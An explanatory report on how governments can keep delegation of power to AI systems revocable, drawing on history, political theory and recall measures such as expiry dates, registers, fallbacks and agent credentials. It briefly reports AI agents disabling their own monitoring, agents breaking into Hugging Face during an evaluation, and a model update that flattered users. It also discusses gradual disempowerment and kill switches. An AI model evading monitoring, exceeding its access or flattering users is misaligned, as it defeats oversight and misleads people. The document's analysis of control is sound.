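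The record of cancelled algorithms may therefore make withdrawal look easier than it is. Most of the cancelled systems that Redden and colleagues found were used in policing, justice or fraud detection, and the people they scored had no reason to miss them. A system that issued permits within an hour would have thousands of satisfied users with reason to object if it were withdrawn. Nobody knows how often governments withdraw systems of that kind.

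Agencies run by people can also find powerful allies. Energy regulators in the EU have the European Commission, which can take a member state to court. It sued Germany, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the federal government had wrongly claimed powers over network charges that belonged to the regulator. The Basel Committee has allies inside the governments that might want to leave it, because its members are those governments' own central banks and supervisors. In 2009, after the financial crisis had damaged the Committee's reputation, the G20 governments urged it to expand, and it grew from 13 jurisdictions to 27. G20 leaders endorsed its new banking standards in 2010, so any of them who attacked the standards would have been going against their own agreement.

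Users have defended AI systems too. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users who liked GPT-4o's warmth protested, some of them as if they had lost a friend, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Thousands of people objected again, but this time OpenAI went ahead.

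A small group of users strongly attached to GPT-4o delayed its withdrawal by six months but couldn't prevent it. Pierson listed three ways in which politicians get cuts past a programme's defenders: hiding the cuts, dividing the defenders and compensating them. OpenAI used compensation, adding settings that let users give newer models a warmer personality. By then, most users had moved on. A government might find withdrawal harder, because OpenAI could decide alone and its unhappy customers could only cancel their subscriptions, whereas citizens attached to a public service can vote. Attachment is also a poor guide to quality, because OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 for flattering users too much.

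The defenders in these cases were people, but some AI agents have also weakened the monitoring of their own work. OpenAI described two such cases in October 2026 and had no settled explanation for them, according to the American broadcaster ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

### Rivals

A country that gives up an AI system may suffer if another country keeps one. Suppose two rival countries both use AI to analyse military intelligence. Each would gain 3 by withdrawing its system, because it would avoid the system's mistakes and no longer depend on its supplier. But if only one withdraws, it loses 5 to the other. The table gives the result for the first country.

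| First country's choice | Second country keeps AI | Second country withdraws |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keep AI | 0 | 5 |
| Withdraw | −2 | 3 |

The first country does better by keeping its system, whatever the second does. The second faces the same choice, so both keep their systems and get 0, although both would get 3 if they withdrew together. If the disadvantage of withdrawing alone were 2 instead of 5, a country that did so would gain 1, and neither would need an agreement to withdraw.

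The argument therefore depends on how much an AI system helps against a particular rival. In military intelligence, it may help a great deal. Michael worried that a single supplier might fall behind the frontier and leave American forces with a worse model than they could have had. An agreement to withdraw together would also be hard to enforce, because inspectors can count missile silos far more easily than copies of a program.

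Most public bodies have no rival that would gain if they stopped using AI. If Denmark's benefits office returned to human caseworkers, Sweden's would gain nothing. A tax authority does face some rivalry, because advisers use AI to find gaps in the tax code and will not stop if the authority does. Ministries also compete for money, so a minister who insists on keeping 400 caseworkers may lose funding to a colleague who promises to manage with 60. But the government creates this pressure and can ease it by changing its budget rules.

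### The gradual disempowerment thesis

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that pressures like these could permanently remove people's influence over their governments even if no AI system seized power. In delegation terms, this would be abdication by a whole society. Voters would keep the legal right to take power back but would have nothing left to bargain with.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states and economies serve people partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because states and companies need people. A government that depends on citizens to work, pay taxes and accept its authority has reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate this second kind of influence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

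They then argue that AI could remove the need. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved into others, but AI may eventually do almost any mental work better and more cheaply. As firms and students expect this, they will invest less in human skills, which makes replacement more likely. In the milder outcome, people remain well off but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and many people struggle to afford necessities.

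People might fail to stop this loss of human influence because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on swaying politics and public opinion, which helps them replace more workers. Anyone who resists also loses out to competitors who don't. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss could become effectively irreversible even if every AI system did what its designers intended.

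**States that already need their citizens less.** Countries rich in oil or gas are the closest test of the first premise. In Qatar and Kuwait, energy revenue pays for most government spending and foreigners do most of the private-sector work, so the state does not need its citizens for taxes or most labour. It still gives them free health care, subsidies and public jobs, but they have limited means of insisting on these benefits. Kuwait had the Gulf's most assertive elected parliament until 2024, when the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution.

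This partly supports the thesis, because rulers stayed generous without needing taxes, but citizens' political power was fragile. Gulf rulers still need the loyalty of citizens who serve as soldiers, police and officials, though AI might reduce that need too. The migrants who build Qatar's roads are a problem for the thesis, because the country could hardly function without their labour, yet they have very little political influence. Being needed seems to help people only if they can withhold their work or organise, which usually depends on rights they already have.

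Statistical studies have reached different conclusions about whether oil harms democracy. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no such effect. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appeared only from the 1970s, when governments took control of their oil from foreign companies. Norway was already an established democracy when it discovered its large oil fields in 1969, and it remained one. This is encouraging for countries with strong institutions, but it is only a partial test because Norway still needed its workers and taxed them.

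**How quickly AI removes the need.** Kulveit and colleagues note that workers' pay has made up about 60% of American national income for over a century. AI would have to reduce that share greatly for their second premise to come true. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to be transformative but argue that the pace will depend more on how people and organisations change than on the technology's capabilities. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

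The Pentagon's experience offers some support for Kapoor and colleagues' view that institutions adopt AI slowly. An official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, where staff couldn't build agents or connect a model to their email. But the same department replaced its main model within months when its leaders demanded it, so institutions do not always move slowly. The thesis also predicts a slow transition. Kapoor and colleagues give reasons to expect more time for a response, which is valuable but does not by itself reverse the trend toward delegation.

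How much influence people lose in total depends on how strongly the pressures reinforce one another. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, and each loss leads, through politics and culture, to a further loss half as large. The losses are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, which add up to 20. If each further loss is 90% as large as the last, the total is 100. If each is at least as large as the last, the total grows without limit. The thesis holds only if this fraction is high or new losses keep arriving from outside, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure the fraction today.

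Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the thesis includes only feedback that makes things worse. People also interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, which would lower the fraction and might reverse the trend. Following the historian Alex Roland, he compares technology to a door that people open and then decide whether to walk through. Societies have rarely lost this much without serious conflict, and Jedlička thinks that conflict could begin early, in response to what people expect AI to do.

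This is a strong objection to predicting the outcome, but a weaker one to saying it is possible. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is closer to the latter, since they propose ways to slow or prevent the outcome. Resistance may also fail to reduce dependence. The Anthropic dispute involved a president, two courts and much of the technology industry, and it ended with the Pentagon using more AI companies than before. Jedlička's own list of social mechanisms includes lock-in, which tends to favour whatever is already in place.

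The claim that competition removes those who resist AI is more convincing for firms than for states. A firm that refuses a cheaper method can go bankrupt within a few years, but states seldom disappear because they are inefficient. North Korea has survived for decades with one of the world's worst-performing economies. A democracy that kept people in its courts and benefits offices would mainly face higher taxes.

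One sign of the change would be a shift in where tax revenue comes from. In the average rich country, personal income tax and social security contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue, and most of that comes from pay. If taxes on AI companies' profits replaced much of this revenue, governments would depend less on their voters' work than any established democracy has.

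## Whether a democracy may give power away for good

Under the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe, voters would lose control without ever being asked. Some parliaments, however, have given up power by recorded vote.

### Two parliaments that voted themselves out of power

On 23 March 1933 the German parliament, the Reichstag, passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94. The act let Adolf Hitler's cabinet make laws by itself, including laws that departed from the constitution. The governing parties lacked the two-thirds majority they needed, so they relied on parties that had supported the democratic Weimar Republic, chiefly the Catholic Centre Party. Only the Social Democrats voted against the act, as the Communist deputies were in jail or in hiding.

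On 10 July 1940, weeks after Germany defeated France, French legislators gave Marshal Philippe Pétain full powers, including the power to write a new constitution. The vote was 570 to 80, with 20 abstentions (Chemins de mémoire, *10 July 1940*). Most of the legislators were democrats, and some wept. Defeat had not made the decision unavoidable, since Belgium and the Netherlands kept their institutions after the Germans invaded, as the economists Lacroix, Méon and Oosterlinck point out for VoxEU (2020).

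An expiry date protects a legislature only if the legislature is still independent when the date arrives. Germany's Enabling Act was due to expire on 1 April 1937, or earlier if another cabinet replaced Hitler's (German History in Documents and Images, *The Enabling Act*, 1933). But by the end of 1933 the Nazis had no legal rivals. An all-Nazi Reichstag renewed the act in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler made it permanent by decree in 1943 (German History in Documents and Images, *Extension of the “Enabling Act”*, 1937).

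*Ruling Oneself Out* (Ermakoff, 2008) compares the two votes and finds three familiar explanations for them incomplete or misleading: that the members had no choice, that they misjudged what would follow, or that they agreed with the new rulers. Ivan Ermakoff, a sociologist, returns to the German evidence in a later essay, *Abdication and political collapse* (Politika). On the day of the vote, a Nazi crowd outside the building demanded full powers, but the Social Democrats, who were in more danger than the Centre Party, still voted no. The Centre Party's leaders also knew what Hitler wanted. Their chairman, Ludwig Kaas, had warned of a Nazi dictatorship in a party bulletin a month earlier. People who agreed with Hitler would hardly have agonised as these members did. Heinrich Brüning, a former chancellor, called the bill "the most monstrous thing that has ever been requested from a parliament".

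Ermakoff's own explanation is that the members wavered and, because few wanted to stand out, each tried to work out what the group would do and then did the same. Kaas told his colleagues before the vote that nobody could bear the responsibility of voting alone. Three members declared their opposition in the party meeting, but the party voted for the bill as a bloc.

An example based on the sociologist Mark Granovetter's work shows how much can depend on one person. Suppose the first of ten deputies will vote yes whatever happens, the second will vote yes once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on. All ten vote yes. Now suppose only the second deputy changes, and needs to see two colleagues commit instead of one. Nobody follows the first deputy, and the bill fails by nine votes to one.

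In France, members had little chance to organise because their parties had collapsed and they received a draft of the bill only the day before the vote. Lacroix and colleagues found that legislators from political families founded by a defender of democracy were 9.6 to 15.1 percentage points more likely to vote no. Among these legislators, those with less experience in parliament and more in local politics were the most likely to vote no. This fits Ermakoff's account, since they had weaker ties to their fellow members. However, only 80 members voted against the bill, so the finding rests on a small group.

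The Social Democrats voted no despite the threats, so threats alone were not enough to secure a yes. But the Centre Party might have voted no if it had not been threatened, and fear is one reason a member might not want to stand out. Ermakoff's account is therefore better at explaining why the same danger moved one party and not another than at showing that the danger was unimportant.

A vote of this kind can also turn out well. In November 1976 the Cortes, the assembly of Spain's dictatorship, voted to replace itself with an elected parliament. In June 1958 French legislators gave Charles de Gaulle a mandate to write a new constitution. Voters approved it in a referendum that September, and the republic it created still holds free elections.

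If a government came to depend on an AI system gradually, there might never be a vote on it. Sorota, in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, describes how an algorithm's recommendation becomes the default and then the rule. Without a vote, nobody can vote against the change, and nobody can later find out who would have supported it. France could award medals in 1945 to the 80 legislators who had refused Pétain because everyone knew who they were. A ministry that is unsure about a system may also adopt it because other ministries have. But a gradual transfer leaves more time to object. Germany had no legal opposition party less than four months after the Enabling Act, whereas an office that has slipped into signing an AI system's drafts can still stop the next year if it has kept enough staff.

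### The argument against permanent transfer

Many democrats think that nobody has the right to give political power away permanently. Their case has three premises:

1. Legislators hold their power from the people, who authorised them to use it but not to pass it on.
2. The people cannot validly give up all their future choices either.
3. The people alive today have no better claim to decide than those who come later.

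Locke defends the first premise in his *Second Treatise* (1689). He writes that the people gave the legislature a power "only to make Laws, and not to make Legislators", so it may not transfer that power to others.

Taken literally, Locke's rule would forbid much of modern government, because agencies write thousands of binding regulations. A defender of agencies can reply that a legislature has not given away its lawmaking power as long as it can still take that power back.

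Locke's rule also leaves open what the people themselves may do. He holds that they alone decide who makes their laws, so a referendum might authorise a transfer that a parliament could not. But he argues that nobody can hand over more power than he has, and that nobody has arbitrary power over his own life. This rules out an absolute ruler but not a permanent transfer of limited powers, and Locke himself calls the legislature "sacred and unalterable" once the community has chosen it.

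John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) supports the second premise with an argument about slavery. English law would not enforce a contract in which a man sold himself as a slave. Mill approved, although he thought society should generally leave people's private choices alone. He argued that we respect a man's choices partly because they are evidence of what suits him. But a man who sells himself "abdicates his liberty", and his staying afterwards is no evidence that he is content, because he cannot leave. Similarly, a government's staying in power is some sign that it suits the electorate only if the electorate can remove it.

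Mill accepted that life constantly requires people to limit their freedom in smaller ways. He doubted that any contract, except perhaps one about money, should be impossible to withdraw from, but he thought that someone who withdraws may owe something to those who relied on the promise. His argument is therefore strong against giving up everything but much weaker against giving up control of interest rates.

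A nation's position is worse than the slave's in one respect, because many of the people who would live under a permanent transfer of power never agreed to it. This is the concern behind the third premise. Thomas Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and in 1789 he suggested to James Madison that every law should lapse after that time. Madison replied that property and government would be insecure if laws kept expiring, and that later generations inherit benefits as well as burdens. British constitutional doctrine is a milder version of Jefferson's idea, in which laws do not lapse but no Parliament can bind its successors, so each may repeal what an earlier one enacted.

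### Limits that protect later choices

Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, addresses the tension between democracy and constitutions that are deliberately hard to change, which most democracies have. He answers that a later majority cannot form without rules it did not choose, because somebody must already have settled who votes, when, and how to count the votes. A rule against abolishing elections restricts one majority for the sake of later ones. St. John, in *Passions and Constraint*, a review of Holmes's later book, notes that this defence treats limits on the majority as useful to democracy itself and does not rest on a theory of individual rights.

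The political theorist Jon Elster compared such limits to Ulysses ordering his sailors to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. In *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, Holmes reports that even Elster later accepted that the comparison explains little. Ulysses already had a crew that obeyed him, but a people has no agreed way to give orders until some rules exist.

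The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raises a different objection. The rope that held Ulysses made no decisions, but a court that enforces a constitution has to judge what the words mean, often on questions that divide the public. The voters have passed the decision to somebody else, so it is misleading to call this self-control. An AI system that applied a fixed formula would be fairly close to the rope. A language model that interpreted a statute afresh in every case would be much more like the court, and a government that made it permanent could not defend the choice simply by citing Ulysses.

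German constitutional law tries to distinguish transfers of power that keep democracy intact from those that end it. The Weimar constitution had let a two-thirds majority change almost anything, which is how the Enabling Act passed. The Basic Law of 1949 protects human dignity and democracy from any amendment. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court had to decide whether the Treaty of Lisbon, which gave more powers to the EU, was compatible with the Basic Law.

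The Court allowed the treaty but set limits. Germany could transfer many powers, but it could not let the EU decide for itself which further powers to take. Parliament had to keep real choices over criminal law, the use of force, taxing and spending, welfare, and subjects such as schools and family law. If Germany wanted to join a European federal state, its people would have to adopt a new constitution. The Court also stressed that every member had the right to leave and that the others could not prevent it. It struck down part of the accompanying German law because parliament would have had too little say over later extensions of EU power. Critics found the list of protected subjects arbitrary and objected to unelected judges defending voters against their own representatives.

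Britain became the first country to use the EU treaty's right to leave. In June 2016, 51.9% of voters in a referendum chose to leave, and Britain left on 31 January 2020, after 47 years as a member. The other governments could not block its departure, but leaving was difficult. The House of Commons rejected the proposed exit agreement three times. The EU had run trade policy throughout Britain's membership, so Britain had few experienced trade negotiators and hired Crawford Falconer, a former New Zealand trade official, as its chief adviser on trade talks.

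Parliament copied the large body of EU law into British law so that it could make changes later. In 2023 the government dropped a plan to let most of what remained lapse at the end of the year, and revoked about 600 measures instead. Northern Ireland still follows many EU rules on goods. Even so, Britain was able to take back power from the EU, partly because it still had a parliament, courts and a civil service that had governed most areas of life throughout its membership.

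The Court's limits apply fairly well to AI. A government could refuse to let a system widen its own task, for instance by choosing which new kinds of case to handle. The government could also keep the main choices about spending and punishment for parliament, and make sure no supplier or foreign partner could stop it from ending the arrangement. But the Court was examining legal powers, and had no reason to ask whether Germany would still have people able to do the work.

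### Better decisions and the right to rule

Even if a government observes all these limits and finds that its system decides better than its officials do, the philosopher David Estlund argues that this would not give the system, or whoever runs it, a right to rule. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks in *Democratic Authority* (2008). A friend who is better with money has no right to run your bank account. Estlund thinks political authority must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are. Rost applies this "expert/boss fallacy" to AI and notes that Daniel Viehoff reaches a similar conclusion without questioning expertise.

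For some tasks, good evidence about performance weakens Estlund's argument. No reasonable person denies that a computer is better than a clerk at adding up pension contributions. But there is no agreed test of whether a country should have higher pensions or lower taxes, so test results could not justify giving a system authority over that choice.

Designers might try to get around this by having the system work out what citizens want. Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* objects that citizens may not have formed those views through informed debate as equals. It adds that correctly predicting citizens' opinions does not replace democracy, in which people decide things together and answer for what they decide.

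Philip Pettit's objection would apply even if everyone agreed that the system was best. In the republican tradition he defends, a person is unfree whenever someone else has uncontrolled power to interfere in her life, even if they never use it. The usual example is a slave whose kindly master lets him do as he likes. Rost concludes that a perfectly benevolent superintelligent ruler would still dominate its citizens if they could not effectively contest its decisions.

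This argument requires someone who dominates. A drought can ruin a farmer without dominating her, because nobody directs it. If an AI system has no will of its own, the people who can alter it are the ones who dominate, and citizens need control over them. The argument must also allow for courts and central banks, whose decisions voters cannot simply overrule. It can do so where people can appeal, argue in public and eventually change the law.

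The best argument on the other side is that officials already fail many people. Suppose officials get 8% of a million benefit claims wrong each year, and a system would get 2% wrong. Keeping the officials means 60,000 more wrong decisions a year, many of them about people who cannot afford a lawyer. Those people never had much control over the official who refused them. According to the philosopher Joseph Raz, an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. They need not understand its reasoning as long as they can judge its record. Robert Dahl argued against rule by experts partly because no group had shown the knowledge and virtue the job requires, and a good enough system might at least show the knowledge.

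These are strong reasons to use the system, but they do not show that the government should give up the ability to stop using it. A good record is evidence of past performance, and Raz's own test requires people to keep checking the system's performance. Keeping staff who could take over costs money but protects claimants if the system gets worse. A permanent transfer makes sense only if whoever holds the right of recall is likely to misuse it, which is also the reason for creating a trustee.

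### Who holds the power of recall

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that AI could give American presidents a degree of control over the executive branch that the law alone never did. The branch employs nearly three million people, who can delay an order, misread it, or not know what the president wants. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, who was used to the army, would give orders as president and find that nothing happened.

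Rozenshtein imagines a White House that trains a model on the president's speeches, orders and posts, and requires officials to check their decisions with it. Staff would periodically show the president a sample of its answers and correct the model. A president who has time for perhaps 30 issues would then have an enforceable opinion on everything, down to wetland permits and organic labels. Rozenshtein gives a simpler example in Goldsmith's interview, *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. A model could score every asylum application, with one president setting it to refuse everyone and the next setting it to be as generous as possible.

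In *On Liberty*, Mill wrote that the Russian Czar could send any official to Siberia but could not govern without the officials or against their will, because they could quietly fail to carry out his decrees. Mill thought this a "melancholy condition" because it defeated reformers too. Rozenshtein suggests that similar resistance from officials may help protect Americans from tyranny.

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) lists some protections that obedient AI systems would remove. An official may refuse an unlawful order, partly for fear of prosecution under a later president. People inside the government can expose abuses, as they did with the massacre at My Lai and the mistreatment of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. When an order takes weeks to carry out, a court has time to stop it. A supplier might refuse in the officials' place, as Anthropic did,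 but a government can find another supplier. O'Keefe and his co-authors do not oppose AI in government, and some of them want it to have a large role.

The interviewer, law professor Jack Goldsmith, asks why more presidential control would be bad, since voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy. Rozenshtein answers that supporters of the idea should imagine a president they detest holding the same power. He admits that the disagreement is then about democracy itself, and whether the president expresses the will of the people better than a balance between the president, Congress and officials. Goldsmith also doubts that the government could build such a system within three to five years, or that any model could learn the wishes of a president who keeps changing them. Rozenshtein largely concedes this for a system covering the whole government, but thinks even a 10% more powerful presidency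 would matter a great deal.

Rozenshtein's argument complicates the case for easy recall, because a leader who can switch a system off at will can usually retrain it too. Suppose any one office-holder has a 10% chance of abusing the power to change a system, and an 80% chance of noticing and acting on a serious fault. If three independent people must agree to any change, the chance of abuse falls from 10% to 0.1%, but the chance of correcting the fault falls from 80% to 51%. If one of the three is a president who can dismiss the other two, they are no longer independent, and the risk of abuse rises back towards 10%.

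How easy it should be to recall a system therefore depends on what the system does. A faulty benefits system harms people every week, so officials should be able to stop it quickly. But a leader who could single-handedly retrain a system that draws electoral districts could tilt the next election and deprive voters of their own power of recall. A districting system that nobody can alter between censuses would be safer for democracy, provided its designers had not biased it at the start.

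## Rules and designs that keep delegation revocable

A legislature can make a districting system hard to alter by statute, but keeping a system easy to withdraw takes continuing work, because an agency can lose its trained staff and readable records without noticing. Most methods for doing this predate AI, so the evidence about them comes mainly from human agencies and ordinary software.

### Expiry dates

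An expiry date ends a delegation unless somebody acts to renew it. This mostly makes it easier to form the coalition needed to end a delegation, because opponents no longer need a majority. In the United States, renewal takes both chambers and the president, so either chamber can end the power by doing nothing, and the president cannot save it with a veto. This gives Congress back some of the control it lost in the *Chadha* ruling.

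Colorado passed the first general "sunset" law in 1976, under which each listed agency closes on a set date unless the legislature votes to keep it. About 35 other states followed within a few years, but around a dozen later repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few important agencies. Texas kept its reviews, and since 1977 its legislature has used them to abolish around 40 agencies and merge or move about 50 more. Most agencies survive with new instructions, which still counts as recall if the instructions tighten control.

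A deadline also gives people leverage on unrelated issues. In 2017 the leader of the Texas Senate held up a bill to keep the state medical board in existence, which nobody in the dispute wanted to abolish, to force a special session on property taxes and on which toilets transgender people could use.

Renewal can become routine, as it has with Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets American agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants. Congress passed it in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, each time after officials warned that a lapse would be dangerous. The deadline still forced a vote on the terms. In 2024 a proposal to require a warrant before searching the collection for Americans' messages failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

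A broader power to demand business records did lapse in March 2020, when the two chambers of Congress could not agree and President Trump threatened a veto. The National Security Agency had already shut down the largest programme that used it. Legislators are more willing to let a power expire when they can see that the work will go on without it, so an expiry date does little to keep an AI system revocable if nobody can replace it.

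Who renews a delegation also matters. A US national emergency ends after a year unless the president continues it, and presidents have continued the one over Iran every year since 1979.

### A register and an explicit act

If staff can start using a chatbot without telling anyone, there is no formal decision to repeal. A government could require a signed order for each delegation, naming the task, the responsible official and the legal basis, and publish all the orders in a register. There would then be an order to revoke, and outsiders could learn from the register that the system exists. Caputo draws a similar lesson from the major questions doctrine.

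Existing registers have large gaps. Britain made its register of algorithms compulsory for central government departments in February 2024, and by January 2025 the register held 33 entries. In 2023, American government auditors found missing or inaccurate information in 15 of the 20 agency AI inventories they checked. Officials lose little by leaving a system out, and listing one exposes them to questions.

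A stricter version would allow AI agents to operate only if they were registered. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry that ties every AI agent to an identified legal person and checks its actions against legal instructions as it works. The paper points out that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to enter a system, but not whether anyone had the legal authority to grant it. This distinction is useful for governments, where a technician can grant access that no statute allows. The scheme is still a proposal, and the paper lists empirical validation among its open questions.

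### Approval when the task grows

Suppose a ministry approves a system to sort applications. A year later the system also suggests an amount for each one, and a year after that it drafts the refusals. Requiring separate approval for each extension protects the legal right to revoke, because the government can withdraw one task and leave the others running. It also protects knowledge, since somebody has to describe the new task before it starts.

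Some existing rules limit how far an AI system can change without approval. Since 2022, American law has let the maker of an AI medical device get advance approval for a plan of future changes, while significant changes outside the plan need a new application. In France, the Constitutional Council ruled in 2018 that an authority may not base a decision about a person solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. Caputo suggests human sign-off on unusually large shifts in what a system does, though he is writing about how AI companies allocate their safety testing.

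Small changes can add up to a large one without any of them reaching the threshold for approval. If only increases of 10% or more in a system's caseload need approval, five successive increases of 9% enlarge the caseload by 54% without approval. Measuring each change against the originally approved task avoids this.

Requiring approval for new uses also does not guarantee that they will be refused. The EU built Eurodac, a fingerprint database, to work out which country should handle an asylum claim, and legislators later openly approved its use by police investigating serious crime. Opponents of the extension lost, but they knew what had changed and which law they would have to amend to reverse it.

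### A fallback that people use

An agency can test whether it can work without an AI system by switching it off for a planned day each quarter. This would reveal missing forms, unreadable files and staff who have never written a decision. Of the measures discussed here, only these shutdowns and the kind of rule modelled earlier, under which people do a fifth of the work themselves, directly protect the agency's ability to work without the system.

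Governments have mostly learned how well their fallbacks work from unplanned shutdowns. In May 2021, Ireland's health service shut down its computers after criminals broke into them. Hospitals went back to paper and cancelled many appointments, and full recovery took about four months. A planned exercise can show which services would stop in the first hour, though it can't reproduce months of disruption.

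A skill that one institution drops can survive in another. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, amid worries about attacks on satellite navigation. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it. A government could similarly reduce the risk of losing skills by having a few regional offices keep working without AI.

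Canada comes closest to requiring a fallback. Its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making grades systems from I to IV by how serious and how reversible their effects are. Systems in the top two grades need contingency plans or backup systems, and a person must make the final decision. A written plan is a weaker safeguard than a test of the fallback. Managers will be tempted to schedule tests for quiet days or bring in extra staff, so an outside auditor should choose the date.

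### Contract terms and a second supplier

A contract can protect the right to revoke with a clause that lets the government leave early for a fixed payment. It can also protect part of the fallback by requiring the supplier to provide the government's records in a format other software can read, hand over the instructions and test cases government staff have written, and help during the change to a new system. Keeping a second company on a small share of the work shows that these terms work in practice.

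Without a usable alternative, an institution can remain dependent on a discredited system, as the British Post Office did. It prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters for thefts that never happened, based on faulty accounts from Horizon, software supplied by Fujitsu. A High Court judge exposed the faults in 2019. Almost nobody defended Horizon after that, but in 2025 the Post Office was still paying Fujitsu to run it because an in-house replacement was years late.

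The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services a right to switch providers with at most two months' notice, and it bans switching charges from January 2027. The right covers the customer's data but does not oblige a supplier to hand over a model, so a ministry that has spent three years adapting one may leave with little more than its files. Having a second supplier protects a ministry from a break with one company, like the Pentagon's with Anthropic, but not from mistakes that both companies' models make.

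### Logs and audits outside the system

Records help a government take back a delegated decision only if the people they might embarrass cannot alter them. Fujitsu's engineers could change sub-postmasters' accounts remotely, but the Post Office denied this for years while courts relied on those accounts. Some AI agents have also weakened the monitoring of their own work. A copy of every input, output and software version should therefore go straight to an auditor, in storage that neither the agency nor the supplier can edit.

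Audits by a body with legal powers have found faults. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that six of the nine Dutch government algorithms it examined failed its basic requirements. Audits are less effective when the audited organisation arranges them. New York City has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but researchers who checked 391 employers found only 18 published audits. Employers could decide for themselves whether the law covered their tool, so a missing audit didn't prove a breach.

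Agencies also have to keep logs until any dispute over a decision is settled. The EU's AI Act requires them to keep logs for at least six months. That minimum may be too short, since the first court challenges to Robodebt came more than two years after the scheme began.

### Withdrawing an agent's credentials

An AI agent that works across several government systems has to prove its identity to each of them, usually with a digital credential. Officials with the legal right to revoke the agent's authority can stop it within minutes by cancelling the credential, without changing the model or asking the supplier.

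If an agent uses an employee's login, nobody can cut it off without locking out the employee, so each agent needs its own credential. An addendum to the Australian Government's AI technical standard therefore tells agencies to give every agent a unique identity and only the access it needs, and to stop agents from giving themselves more. Agencies must also set minimum technical requirements for "kill switches".

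Officials may revoke an AI agent's credential and find that other systems still accept it, as happened with website certificates. Every secure website has a certificate, which the issuer can revoke if thieves copy it. But browsers often accepted revoked certificates because checking was slow or the list of revoked certificates was unavailable. The industry has responded by shortening certificates' lives, and the maximum will fall to 47 days in 2029. An agent's credential can expire much sooner. If an agent makes 10,000 decisions in an eight-hour day and its credential lasts 15 minutes, it can make at most about 310 more decisions after officials refuse to renew it.

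A government could connect this to the register so that a credential renews only while a valid order authorizes it. Access would then end when the legal authority lapsed.

Cancelling a credential does not reverse payments the agent has already made. A capable agent may also find another way in. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Blycha and colleagues note that newer products confine each agent to a sealed environment and can use separate hardware to quarantine it without its cooperation.

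### What current law requires

In September 2026, the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government warned in *Governing with agentic AI* that the capabilities of these systems are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. The rules in force or on the way mostly concern knowledge, and none requires having enough people trained to take over from the AI.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Suppliers must design them so that a human overseer can decide "not to use the high-risk AI system" in a given case, override its output, or halt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The overseer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Other articles require agencies to give overseers the necessary training and authority, and to register their systems. Police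 and migration uses are registered in a section the public cannot see. National regulators can order an unlawful system off the market.

These duties do not yet bind a benefits agency. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July and moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the later date covers access to essential services, and gives 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, accordingly shows the Act taking full effect in 2028. Systems already in use have longer to comply, unless their design changes significantly. For those systems, the Act as passed in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030.

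The White House budget office issued two memos on AI in April 2025. M-25-21 requires agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI, offer people a way to appeal, and stop uses that do not comply. It also calls for an "appropriate fail-safe" when practicable, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements in writing. Under M-25-22, which covers purchasing, contracts should protect the agency from lock-in, with terms on, for example, "data and model portability", and should specify how suppliers give notice before adding new AI features. Neither memo covers national security systems, so they would not have helped the Pentagon replace Claude on its classified networks.

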